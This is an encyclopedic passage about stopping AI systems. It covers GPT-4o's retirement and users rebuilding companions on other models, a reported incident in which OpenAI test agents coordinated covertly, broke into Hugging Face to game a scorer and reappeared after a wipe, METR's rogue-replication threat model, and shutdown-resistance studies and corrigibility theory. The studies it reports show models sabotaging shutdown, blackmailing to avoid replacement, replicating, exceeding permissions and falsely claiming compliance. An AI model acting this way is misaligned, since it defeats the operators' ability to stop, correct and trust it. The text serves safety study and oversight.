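- **Removal from the API.** Wu reports that developers lost chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, on 17 February. They lost the original May 2024 version on 23 October, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI will shut down the last two versions on 14 January 2027, though it says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards.
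- **Deletion of the weights.** OpenAI has not announced this. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, writes that retiring a model almost never means deleting it.

The campaigners have reduced their demands as these dates have passed. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that they first asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, then to publish its weights, or at least promise not to delete them. It reports that OpenAI has not responded.

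### How users moved their companions

A chatbot's weights are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. Anything specific to one user comes from text that the service adds to each request, such as earlier messages, saved notes and the user's instructions. A companion on ChatGPT therefore consists of weights that OpenAI controls and text that the user can copy. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes people collecting character summaries, exported chats and memory files to move a companion's "essence" to another service.

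For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues studied such people between October and December 2025, after GPT-4o's first removal but before its second. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, interviewed 13 people, and ran a survey, keeping 43 of 502 responses after screening out spam and poor answers. About a third of the Reddit discussions were about model changes and ways of coping with them.

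Several interviewees had moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, the French chatbot Le Chat or a model on their own computer. They usually copied their memory files and instructions into the new service. Many also repeated particular phrases or inside jokes to bring back the companion's familiar manner. Some said the companion had encouraged the move or said it was afraid of disappearing. A model playing a devoted partner might well say such things whether or not it has any preferences, but they may still persuade the user to help it move.

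Other users went back to GPT-4o through the API. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some also used the original model to train their own version, a small-scale form of distillation. Since 17 February, the newest version developers can use has been one from November 2024. According to 量子位, a coalition of campaigners asked in July 2026 for the weights of a version from March 2025. People who still pay OpenAI for GPT-4o may therefore not be getting the version they miss.

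### How close the recreations came

Users' own reports vary. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees reported that a companion moved to Grok said the same things as before but was "maybe a little less poetic". Another accepted that the companion would be slightly different. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which studied Chinese users whose companions were disrupted during a change in national regulation, found a wider range of reactions. Some called the rebuilt companion "still him", while others called it "a copy" or "a stranger". Some felt they were talking to a stranger even though the saved material had survived.

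Facts seem to transfer between models better than manner. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores a persona's past conversations outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones for each reply. The researchers moved one persona between several models, regularly cleared the recent conversation, and hid the useful memories among 5.1 million characters of irrelevant text. The persona stayed fairly consistent on general-purpose models, but small models often failed to follow the system's rules, and models made for role-play became theatrical.

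Those results depend heavily on whether a program or a person scores the answers. In one of the tests, an automatic scorer accepted 54% of the answers and human reviewers accepted 100%. Some of the researchers work for a technology company. The character was also not one that users knew from GPT-4o.

It is also unclear how much the newer models differ from GPT-4o. Users called them cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and did not find a difference in empathy. Users may have been reacting to something else, such as a change in style or more frequent safety warnings.

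Their impressions are an imprecise guide in any case. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of the same Reddit forum, found that 22% of discussions about models mentioned a companion's personality drifting while the version stayed the same. OpenAI may have changed something without announcing it. Since September 2025, for instance, ChatGPT had sometimes passed emotional conversations to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. But chatbots also vary from one reply to the next, and a worried user may read too much into that. Better evidence would come from a blind test in which users talked to GPT-4o and a recreation with the same memory files, then tried to tell which was which.

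Some protesters wanted GPT-4o for practical tasks rather than companionship. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These people chose to join a campaign, so the proportions among all users could be quite different. Someone who had spent months adapting prompts to GPT-4o would need a model that responded to those prompts in the same way, which memory files would not provide.

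### Which recreation is the same AI?

The simplest answer is that an AI is the same if its weights are the same. By this standard, GPT-4o was one model across millions of simultaneous conversations, and it would remain the same model on another company's servers. But OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times, and the April 2025 update that made it flatter users lasted only days. Applied strictly, the standard implies that each update created a new AI, and that "GPT-4o" was a brand name for a series of them.

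A different answer is that the memory and instructions matter, whatever weights they run on. The philosopher David Chalmers gives some support to this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which argues that users talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a thread of conversation and memory rather than to the model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this with an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart although no single machine holds it throughout. On this view, a companion could perhaps survive a move from ChatGPT to Claude if enough of the thread went with it.

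*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues against this. As a model reads a conversation, it calculates lists of numbers for each word, and these numbers shape what it writes next. Suppose a model has begun a line of verse with "His hunger" and is already preparing to end it with "rabbit". If another model takes over at that point, it receives the words but not the numbers that carry the plan, which it couldn't use anyway because they only work with the first model's weights. The paper concludes that the conversation has hosted two minds, one after the other.

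Running the same weights on the same text would produce nearly the same numbers again, so saving both preserves much more than saving the text alone. But this matters less to someone who only wants a companion that remembers last week's conversation, since a new model can learn what was said from the saved text.

By the loosest definition, any model that behaves like GPT-4o counts as a rebuilt version, even if another developer trained it independently. Such a model is a replacement, because nothing passes to it from GPT-4o, but users and regulators can usually observe only behaviour. OpenAI moved towards such a replacement when it used feedback about GPT-4o's warmth to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

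### What was the retirement for?

We can judge whether a stop worked without settling the philosophical questions. Each kind of return defeats some purposes of a stop but not others. The following comparison is this reference's own.

| Purpose of the stop | Same weights | Same memory, different weights | Similar behaviour, independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free the developer's hardware | Defeated only if the developer runs them | Not defeated | Not defeated |
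| End a harmful pattern of behaviour | Defeated | Partly defeated, depending on the new model | Defeated if the harmful part is similar |
| Remove a dangerous ability | Defeated | Defeated only if the new model has the ability | Defeated if it has the ability |
| Destroy a model built from unlawfully obtained data | Defeated | Not defeated | Not defeated |

OpenAI's notice is mainly about the first purpose, and the retirement achieves it. A companion that now runs on Grok costs OpenAI nothing, and one that runs on a newer OpenAI model uses a system OpenAI was operating anyway.

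Other people wanted the retirement for the second purpose. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) alleged that GPT-4o encouraged suicide in young people and detached adults from reality. The organisation is involved in lawsuits against OpenAI, so these are one side's allegations. But OpenAI itself had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

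If the danger came from an agreeable character that a user talked to for months, moving that character to another model could bring some of the danger back. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants wrote instructions meant to avoid triggering safety features, and one used "glow" in place of "love" for the same reason. Several praised Grok for having fewer restrictions. But the new model's training still affects its replies. One survey respondent was pleased that a companion on GPT-5 was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

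Suppose that 30% of GPT-4o's remaining users rebuild a companion, and that the new version gives harmful answers half as often. If the harm had been spread evenly across users, 15% of it would continue (0.3 × 0.5). But the people who rebuild are probably the most attached, and if they had suffered 80% of the harm, 40% of it would continue (0.8 × 0.5). These invented figures leave out people who never used GPT-4o. The retirement protects them from becoming attached to it, even if every existing user finds a substitute.

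To end the harmful pattern, a regulator would therefore need an order that describes the behaviour, for example by limiting how often a chatbot may encourage self-harm in a standard test. An order that named GPT-4o or its weights would achieve little. A rule about behaviour would also cover independently trained models, but someone would have to keep testing them, and a short test could miss behaviour that emerges only after months of conversation.

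### When the developer keeps the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls this a small and inexpensive step. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would cost about $40 a month to store at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. Keeping a model available to the public is much more expensive because each model needs its own share of the chips. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers.

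Anthropic's promise to preserve a model's weights makes retirement a suspension, since Anthropic can start the model again whenever it chooses. Claude Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026 with hardly any interruption. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it remains available to all paying users of the company's chatbot, and to developers on request. Anthropic does not promise this access for other models, so the commitment to preserve weights gives users no right to talk to a model again.

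The promise also depends on Anthropic's survival. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes. That would make the models less likely to be lost, but another party could then restart them or let them leak. OpenAI has made no comparable public promise about GPT-4o. If it has kept the weights, it could probably bring the model back about as quickly as it did in August 2025, but deleting every copy would make that impossible.

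Preserving the weights of a model that is merely out of date has little downside and lets researchers keep studying it, but preserving a dangerous model's weights leaves a file that someone could steal or a later management could use. A government that ordered a permanent stop would have to decide who keeps the weights and who may approve a restart, or else require their destruction, which it could not easily verify.

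Anthropic also has a safety reason for keeping weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes took harmful actions when it had no other way to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if retirement does not mean deletion. That might help with a model trying to preserve itself, if it believes the promise. It would help less with a model trying to finish a task, because stored weights cannot do any work.

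## AI agents that act or copy themselves beyond their operator's reach

An AI agent can be hard to stop even if it does not value its own survival. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while looking for a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that they were its own.

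### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but each agent was supposed to work alone and without direct internet access. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

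The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which ended at 13 July, and could redact the report.

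ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. Most of the agents already had the right string through a shortcut, but they expected the program to check how they had got it. OpenAI's program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

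A few agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." But of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. It closed the hole that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers, and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Its staff had asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers. A developer has no control over copies run this way, which made the model dependable in an emergency but also makes it impossible to recall.

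OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alarm went off inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Actions, instances and weights

Someone who wants to stop an agent can block an action, end an instance or secure the weights. Blocking an action closes a route or cancels a password but leaves the agent running. Ending an instance leaves the weights intact. Securing the weights prevents people and other AI agents from starting or copying the model without permission. In July, Hugging Face could only block actions, and OpenAI had to end instances and secure the weights.

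| Stop | Who did it | When | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 13 July | Agents still running at OpenAI |
| End the agents' runs | OpenAI | From 19 July, with a last version found on 29 July | The weights |
| Lock down the research model's weights | OpenAI | By 23 July | Files in restricted storage |

Hugging Face's block protected Hugging Face but did not end the activity. The agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after that day's alarm.

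OpenAI could end the activity this way because the models directing the agents ran on its own chips throughout, even when the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents copied their own weights. If they had, OpenAI would also have had to find the copies.

Even so, OpenAI did not find and shut down one little-used version of the research model until 29 July, ten days after the alarm. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling to the public with more safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that holds outside the tests, restoring the safeguards was a reasonable alternative to withdrawing the model.

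### A stop that lasted 68 hours

OpenAI had already stopped the agents once, without fully understanding what it was stopping. In May, the agents had built an earlier message board in a service that OpenAI ran for agents to install software. On 4 July, their heavy use of the service crashed it. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this happened to wipe the board.

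Testing resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents had set up a new board, 68 hours after OpenAI opened the incident. They had also regained internet access.

These were new instances, but the research model behind them had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication between agents. Wiping the board therefore deleted the messages, but the habit of looking for such a board remained in the model's weights. In the terms used for companies, the model reconstituted its old activity on a rebuilt host.

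The people leading the 5 July response did not know about the board, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A longer pause on 5 July might have given these teams time to compare what they knew.

On 19 July, a different research model found files that the agents had left behind in the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this episode. It was replacement rather than reconstitution, so ending every instance of the first model would not have prevented it.

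Stopping individual instances would have achieved little for a similar reason. About ten hours after one agent started the July board, a newer agent with the same task arrived. The first agent passed on its research, and the newer one went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, however, a large share of the runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. The attack on Hugging Face then slowed markedly. METR could not find out why the runs had ended, and thinks a lack of useful results also contributed to the slowdown. Still, the episode suggests that stopping many agents together works better than stopping them one by one.

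OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company. For the most serious alarms, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants to automate such shutdowns. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the next one may be harder to catch.

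### What rogue replication would require

In November 2024 METR set out what would have to happen for AI agents to survive without an operator, which it called *rogue replication*:

1. **Obtain the weights.** Someone steals or publishes them, or an agent copies its own.
2. **Pay for compute.** The agents earn or steal enough money to rent or buy chips.
3. **Spread.** They use the surplus to start more copies.
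4. **Survive removal.** Enough copies keep running while companies and police try to shut them down.

METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents copying themselves and acting beyond their operator's reach on a large scale. It estimated, for example, that a 5% share of one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought the copies could be difficult to remove because they might be spread among many small groups of computers, with nobody in charge of all of them. Police who shut down one group would still have to find the others, and the surviving copies could replace those that had been lost. LLaMA's weights were also impossible to recall once many people had them, but they needed people to run them, which rogue agents would not.

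Each stage also limits what a copy can do. A simple model, which is this reference's own and comes from no source, shows how the limits interact. Suppose each copy earns e dollars a month and costs c dollars to run, that starting a new copy costs k dollars, and that defenders shut down a share d of the copies every month. If the agents spend all their profit on new copies, the population changes each month by

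(e − c) / k − d

One copy of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, a very large model, would need at least 18 chips even in compressed form. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the copy costs about $26,000 a month to run. Suppose each copy earns $30,000 a month and starting another costs another $26,000. The population then grows by about 15% a month if nobody interferes, but shrinks by about 5% a month if defenders remove a fifth of the copies each month. If each copy earns $39,000 instead, the population grows by 30% a month despite the removals, and doubles in under three months.

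A small model that fits on one chip would cost only about $1,400 a month to run, but would probably earn less and make more mistakes. Income per copy would also fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete with one another, with human criminals, and with businesses that can run newer models legally. Defenders would also get better at recognising the copies. They could therefore succeed without removing every copy, as long as they removed copies faster than new ones appeared, although even a shrinking population could do serious harm before it died out.

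### METR's judgement in May 2026

By early 2026, METR could study this inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR published its conclusions in May and summarises them in its *Progress Report* (2026). It judged it plausible that the companies' own agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing about it or allowing it, and that they had a reason to do so. But it also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

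The most likely motive was to get more computing power for a task the agent already had. In a transcript about the report, Wiblin (2026) explains that an agent working for an employee can often use that employee's tools, including those that start cloud jobs. That access might be enough to run one copy of a leading model.

Going further would be much harder. A growing deployment would appear in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and one inconsistency could expose all of it. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and found many weaknesses in the company's monitoring. The researcher still expected such a model to be caught within days, or at most weeks. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, so an agent that had taken over one employee's account could not get them without a second approval. Wiblin knew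 of no such rule at Meta or xAI.

Money would be another obstacle. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four attempts. In the model above, that makes e zero, and the copies disappear as soon as their savings run out.

The July incident fits METR's judgement fairly well. The agents did unauthorised things for about two months while different teams noticed parts of the problem, but they could not keep going once OpenAI made stopping them a priority. They were not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the runs and was paying for the chips. But the stop on 5 July was a response to a known security breach, and the agents were running again within days. A company may not recognise at first that an incident deserves its full effort.

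METR also warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible in the following months. Its conclusions cover models from early 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

### Tests of copying

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the abilities an AI would need for rogue replication. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families and cover obtaining money and compute, taking model weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. Of the five models the institute tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of nine.

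That score is generous because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 50% chance of being credited with solving the task (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but not an agent that someone will shut down after its first mistake.

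The models could rent cloud servers and take weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves, but were improving quickly. Models have become far more capable since then, so these results are weak evidence of what the best ones can do now.

An AI agent doesn't have to steal its weights to copy itself if anyone can download them. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents based on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had created working copies of themselves on request in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. Those agents could access their own weights as ordinary files. An agent based on Claude or GPT-5.6 would first have to get its weights out of the developer's protected storage, which is a different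 and much harder problem. Success rates for open-weight models therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a closed model could escape.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents running on 21 different models would make too many copies of themselves when nobody had told them to make any. In one setting, the agent ran an online service on a cluster of computers and had to keep its response time under 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The sensible solution was to add two more copies of the service. Each model had ten trials.

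| Model | Made at least one copy | Made more copies than needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32b, with reasoning | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32b, without reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 added two copies every time, while Qwen-2.5-72b added an average of 6.6. More than half of the models in the study showed a marked tendency to copy themselves too much. Reasoning before acting seemed to help, at least for the Qwen models.

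Each model had only ten trials, so small differences between models mean little. A model that never made too many copies in those trials could still have a true rate of doing so as high as 31%. The study's term for this behaviour, "uncontrolled self-replication", is also rather strong. The agents used an ordinary command to expand a service on a cluster they had permission to manage, and any operator could have reversed it. No agent had to take protected weights, find money or avoid removal.

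In a variation of the experiment that is more relevant to stopping agents, the researchers kept the task the same but told the agents not to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying itself entirely, and o4-mini did so in only 20% of trials. But Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made too many copies, still made copies in every trial. An agent can limit how much it does and still ignore a prohibition that conflicts with its task.

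### Tests of resistance to shutdown

An agent that can avoid a stop might still accept it. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known test of this, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program and kept working, in up to 97% of trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Other models rarely or never disabled the program.

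The models may simply have prioritized finishing the problems, which they could not do once switched off. Clearer and stronger instructions reduced the sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in more varied situations. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, train a replacement or give up some of its access. The agent can then act through simulated tools. Two AI judges rate its behaviour, and fixed rules check the tool records to see whether the agent did what the person needed.

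Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the decision in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the person did not get the needed result. Agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power, at 69%. This is a problem for operators, who may prefer to limit an agent's permissions before shutting it down.

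In 43% of the cases of resistance, the agent seemed to comply in the conversation, but the tool records showed that it never took the step it said it would take or had taken. An operator therefore needs to check that the agent has actually stopped.

Agents facing deletion blocked it in 24% of episodes, compared with 12% for agents facing only restrictions. This gives some support to Anthropic's hope that models will resist retirement less if the company keeps their weights, although the experiment did not test a promise to keep them. The lower stakes reduced only resistance in which agents mentioned their own fate, and did not make agents that resisted for the sake of a task more willing to stop.

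### Why the rates differ so much

The 97% and 26.4% figures are not directly comparable. Schlatter and colleagues' 97% is the highest rate for any model under any version of the instructions, whereas *SURVAIVAL*'s 26.4% is an average over all its models and scenarios. *SURVAIVAL* also counts arguing, stalling and even handing the decision back to the person, while Schlatter and colleagues counted only interference with the shutdown. The *SURVAIVAL* rate would be even lower under that narrower definition.

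The design of a test can raise or lower the measured rate of resistance. A contrived test often gives the agent one goal, one obstacle and an easy way to remove the obstacle, so resistance is more likely than in ordinary work, where the agent could ask someone or do something else. But a contrived test is also easier to recognise as a test, and a model that recognises it may behave better.

In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which *SURVAIVAL* cites, Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the samples in which it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The two groups of samples may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. Still, a low blackmail rate in an obvious test is weak evidence that a model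 will accept a real shutdown.

Other results conflict. One study found that a threat of deletion made Gemini 3 Pro scheme more under a particular set of instructions. Another found that a warning of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents broke rules to finish a task. Because the studies used different models, tasks and measures, it is hard to know which difference explains the conflict. *SURVAIVAL* improves on these studies by changing one pressure at a time within the same scenarios, but its people and tools are simulated.

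Evidence from real use is scarcer. In its May assessment, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case of an agent taking extreme actions to gain long-term power.

According to METR, some agents in the July incident volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the test, because the results would help the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Testing whether a single instance accepts shutdown would have missed much of what made these agents hard to stop, because the others could continue using the results.

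## The shutdown button and the successor that ignores it

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident ended their own runs. This is less strange than it sounds, because an agent that values only a task has no reason to protect itself for its own sake. It has a reason to keep the task going, but another agent may be able to do that equally well. Theorists had worked out much of this before such agents existed, while trying to describe an agent that would accept being switched off and would not leave behind a *successor agent*, a copy or other program that carries on its work.

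### Why most goals favour carrying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) made the basic argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*, using the deliberately harmless example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so a plan that makes unplugging less likely scores better by the robot's own standard, and a capable enough robot will choose it. The argument does not depend on a survival instinct, and it applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

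The same reasoning favours making copies. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) points out that a chess player that can play more chess by copying itself should try to do so. If the copies run in different places, losing one of them also matters less. A successor doesn't have to be a copy, because any "proxy agent" that promotes the same goal will do. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used proxies to explain why built-in restrictions might fail. If programmers gave a system an aversion to altering its own code, the system could build a second program to do the altered calculations.

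Omohundro argues that copies would still usually try to preserve themselves, since each can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that preserving the goal is more fundamental than preserving the agent. People tend to see survival as more fundamental because it is usually one of the things they ultimately want. Preserving one particular implementation may hardly matter to software that can copy itself.

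An agent may therefore accept shutdown in a test because a successor is likely to finish its task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a successor would have an 85% chance. With no successor, shutdown cuts the chance that the task gets finished from 90% to zero, so the agent has a strong reason to resist. If a successor is ready, shutdown cuts that chance only to 85%. The agent then has little reason to resist, but the operator also achieves little by switching it off.

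### Does usefulness to a goal predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would help a goal to what an agent will do. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes and well-being, and that staying on may help with one but conflict with another. To predict the agent's behaviour, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has. For instance, an agent that values finishing a task at 10 and obeying its operator at 15 will shut down when asked, even though staying on would help with the task.

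Thorstad mainly asks whether agents would resist shutdown when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The argument needs still more support in that case, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a more formal version of the argument. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a press of its shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. Likewise, a request to shut down may change what an agent prefers. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm,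 and an agent that cares about people's wishes is no longer indifferent between obeying and tampering.

Thorstad also examines a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assumed that training leaves an agent's behaviour in new situations completely open. If every set of goals that fits the training is equally likely, most can favour staying on, because there are many ways to stay on and only one way to shut down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

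These objections seem right as far as they go. Omohundro's wording allows for goals that counteract the drives, so the disagreement is mostly about which goals training produces and how strong they are. Experiments on today's models can't settle it, since some models nearly always accept shutdown and others often resist. But Thorstad explicitly leaves aside whether an agent will preserve its operators' ability to stop it as it changes or creates other systems. The dog can obey the order only because it hears it. An obedient agent could still have built a successor that never receives the request to stop, long before anyone makes it.

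### A model with a button

The best-known attempt to cover successors is *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at Oxford. The paper calls an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The agent must also not deceive them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and may create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

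They study shutdown in a model with three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁, which may include building a successor.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, a₂, which may be to shut down.

The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected *utility*, a number that scores each outcome. The programmers start with two scoring rules. U_N describes the normal task, though it may be flawed, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards a proper shutdown. They want to combine these into one rule, U, that meets five requirements:

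1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10. If shutting down is worth only 2, the agent loses 8 whenever someone presses the button, so it will accept a smaller loss to prevent a press, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent gains from a press and might do something alarming on purpose to provoke one. Soares and colleagues prove both results as their first two theorems.

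Soares and colleagues object to penalising an agent for deceiving people, blocking the button or building disobedient successors, because the agent would then have a reason to search for harmful acts that the penalties fail to describe. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They try instead to remove the agent's incentive for such behaviour, using a technique of Armstrong's.

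### Paying the agent not to care

The technique adds a compensation term, f, to the score after a press:

U = U_N if there is no press

U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the task score the agent expects if it takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. The first part of f gives the agent what it would have gained without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. After any first action, the agent therefore expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button.

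The agent still shuts down after a press, because its final action can no longer change f and it can only improve its score by doing well on U_S (Theorem 3). By Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions entirely by the task score it expects from each if nobody presses the button, so it won't give up even a little of that score to make a press more or less likely.

But Theorem 4 also means that the agent will not give up anything to make its successors obey the button. This reference's own example shows why. Suppose the agent can build either a successor that ignores the button or one that obeys it but does the task very slightly less well.

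| | Ignores the button | Obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Task score with no press | 10 | 9.99 |
| Shutdown score after a press | −1000 | 0 |
| Compensation, f | 1010 | 9.99 |
| Total after a press, with compensation | 10 | 9.99 |

The compensation cancels the loss of 1000, so the agent compares only 10 with 9.99 and builds the successor that ignores the button. It would do the same if the loss were a billion. Theorem 6 states that, in general, the agent prefers the action with the better task score, however small the advantage and however bad the outcome if the button is pressed. The compensation exists only in the agent's scoring, so the programmers still have a machine they can't switch off.

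Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could program the machines to halt safely when the shutdown button is pressed, but it would not do so if that took any time or computing power away from the task.

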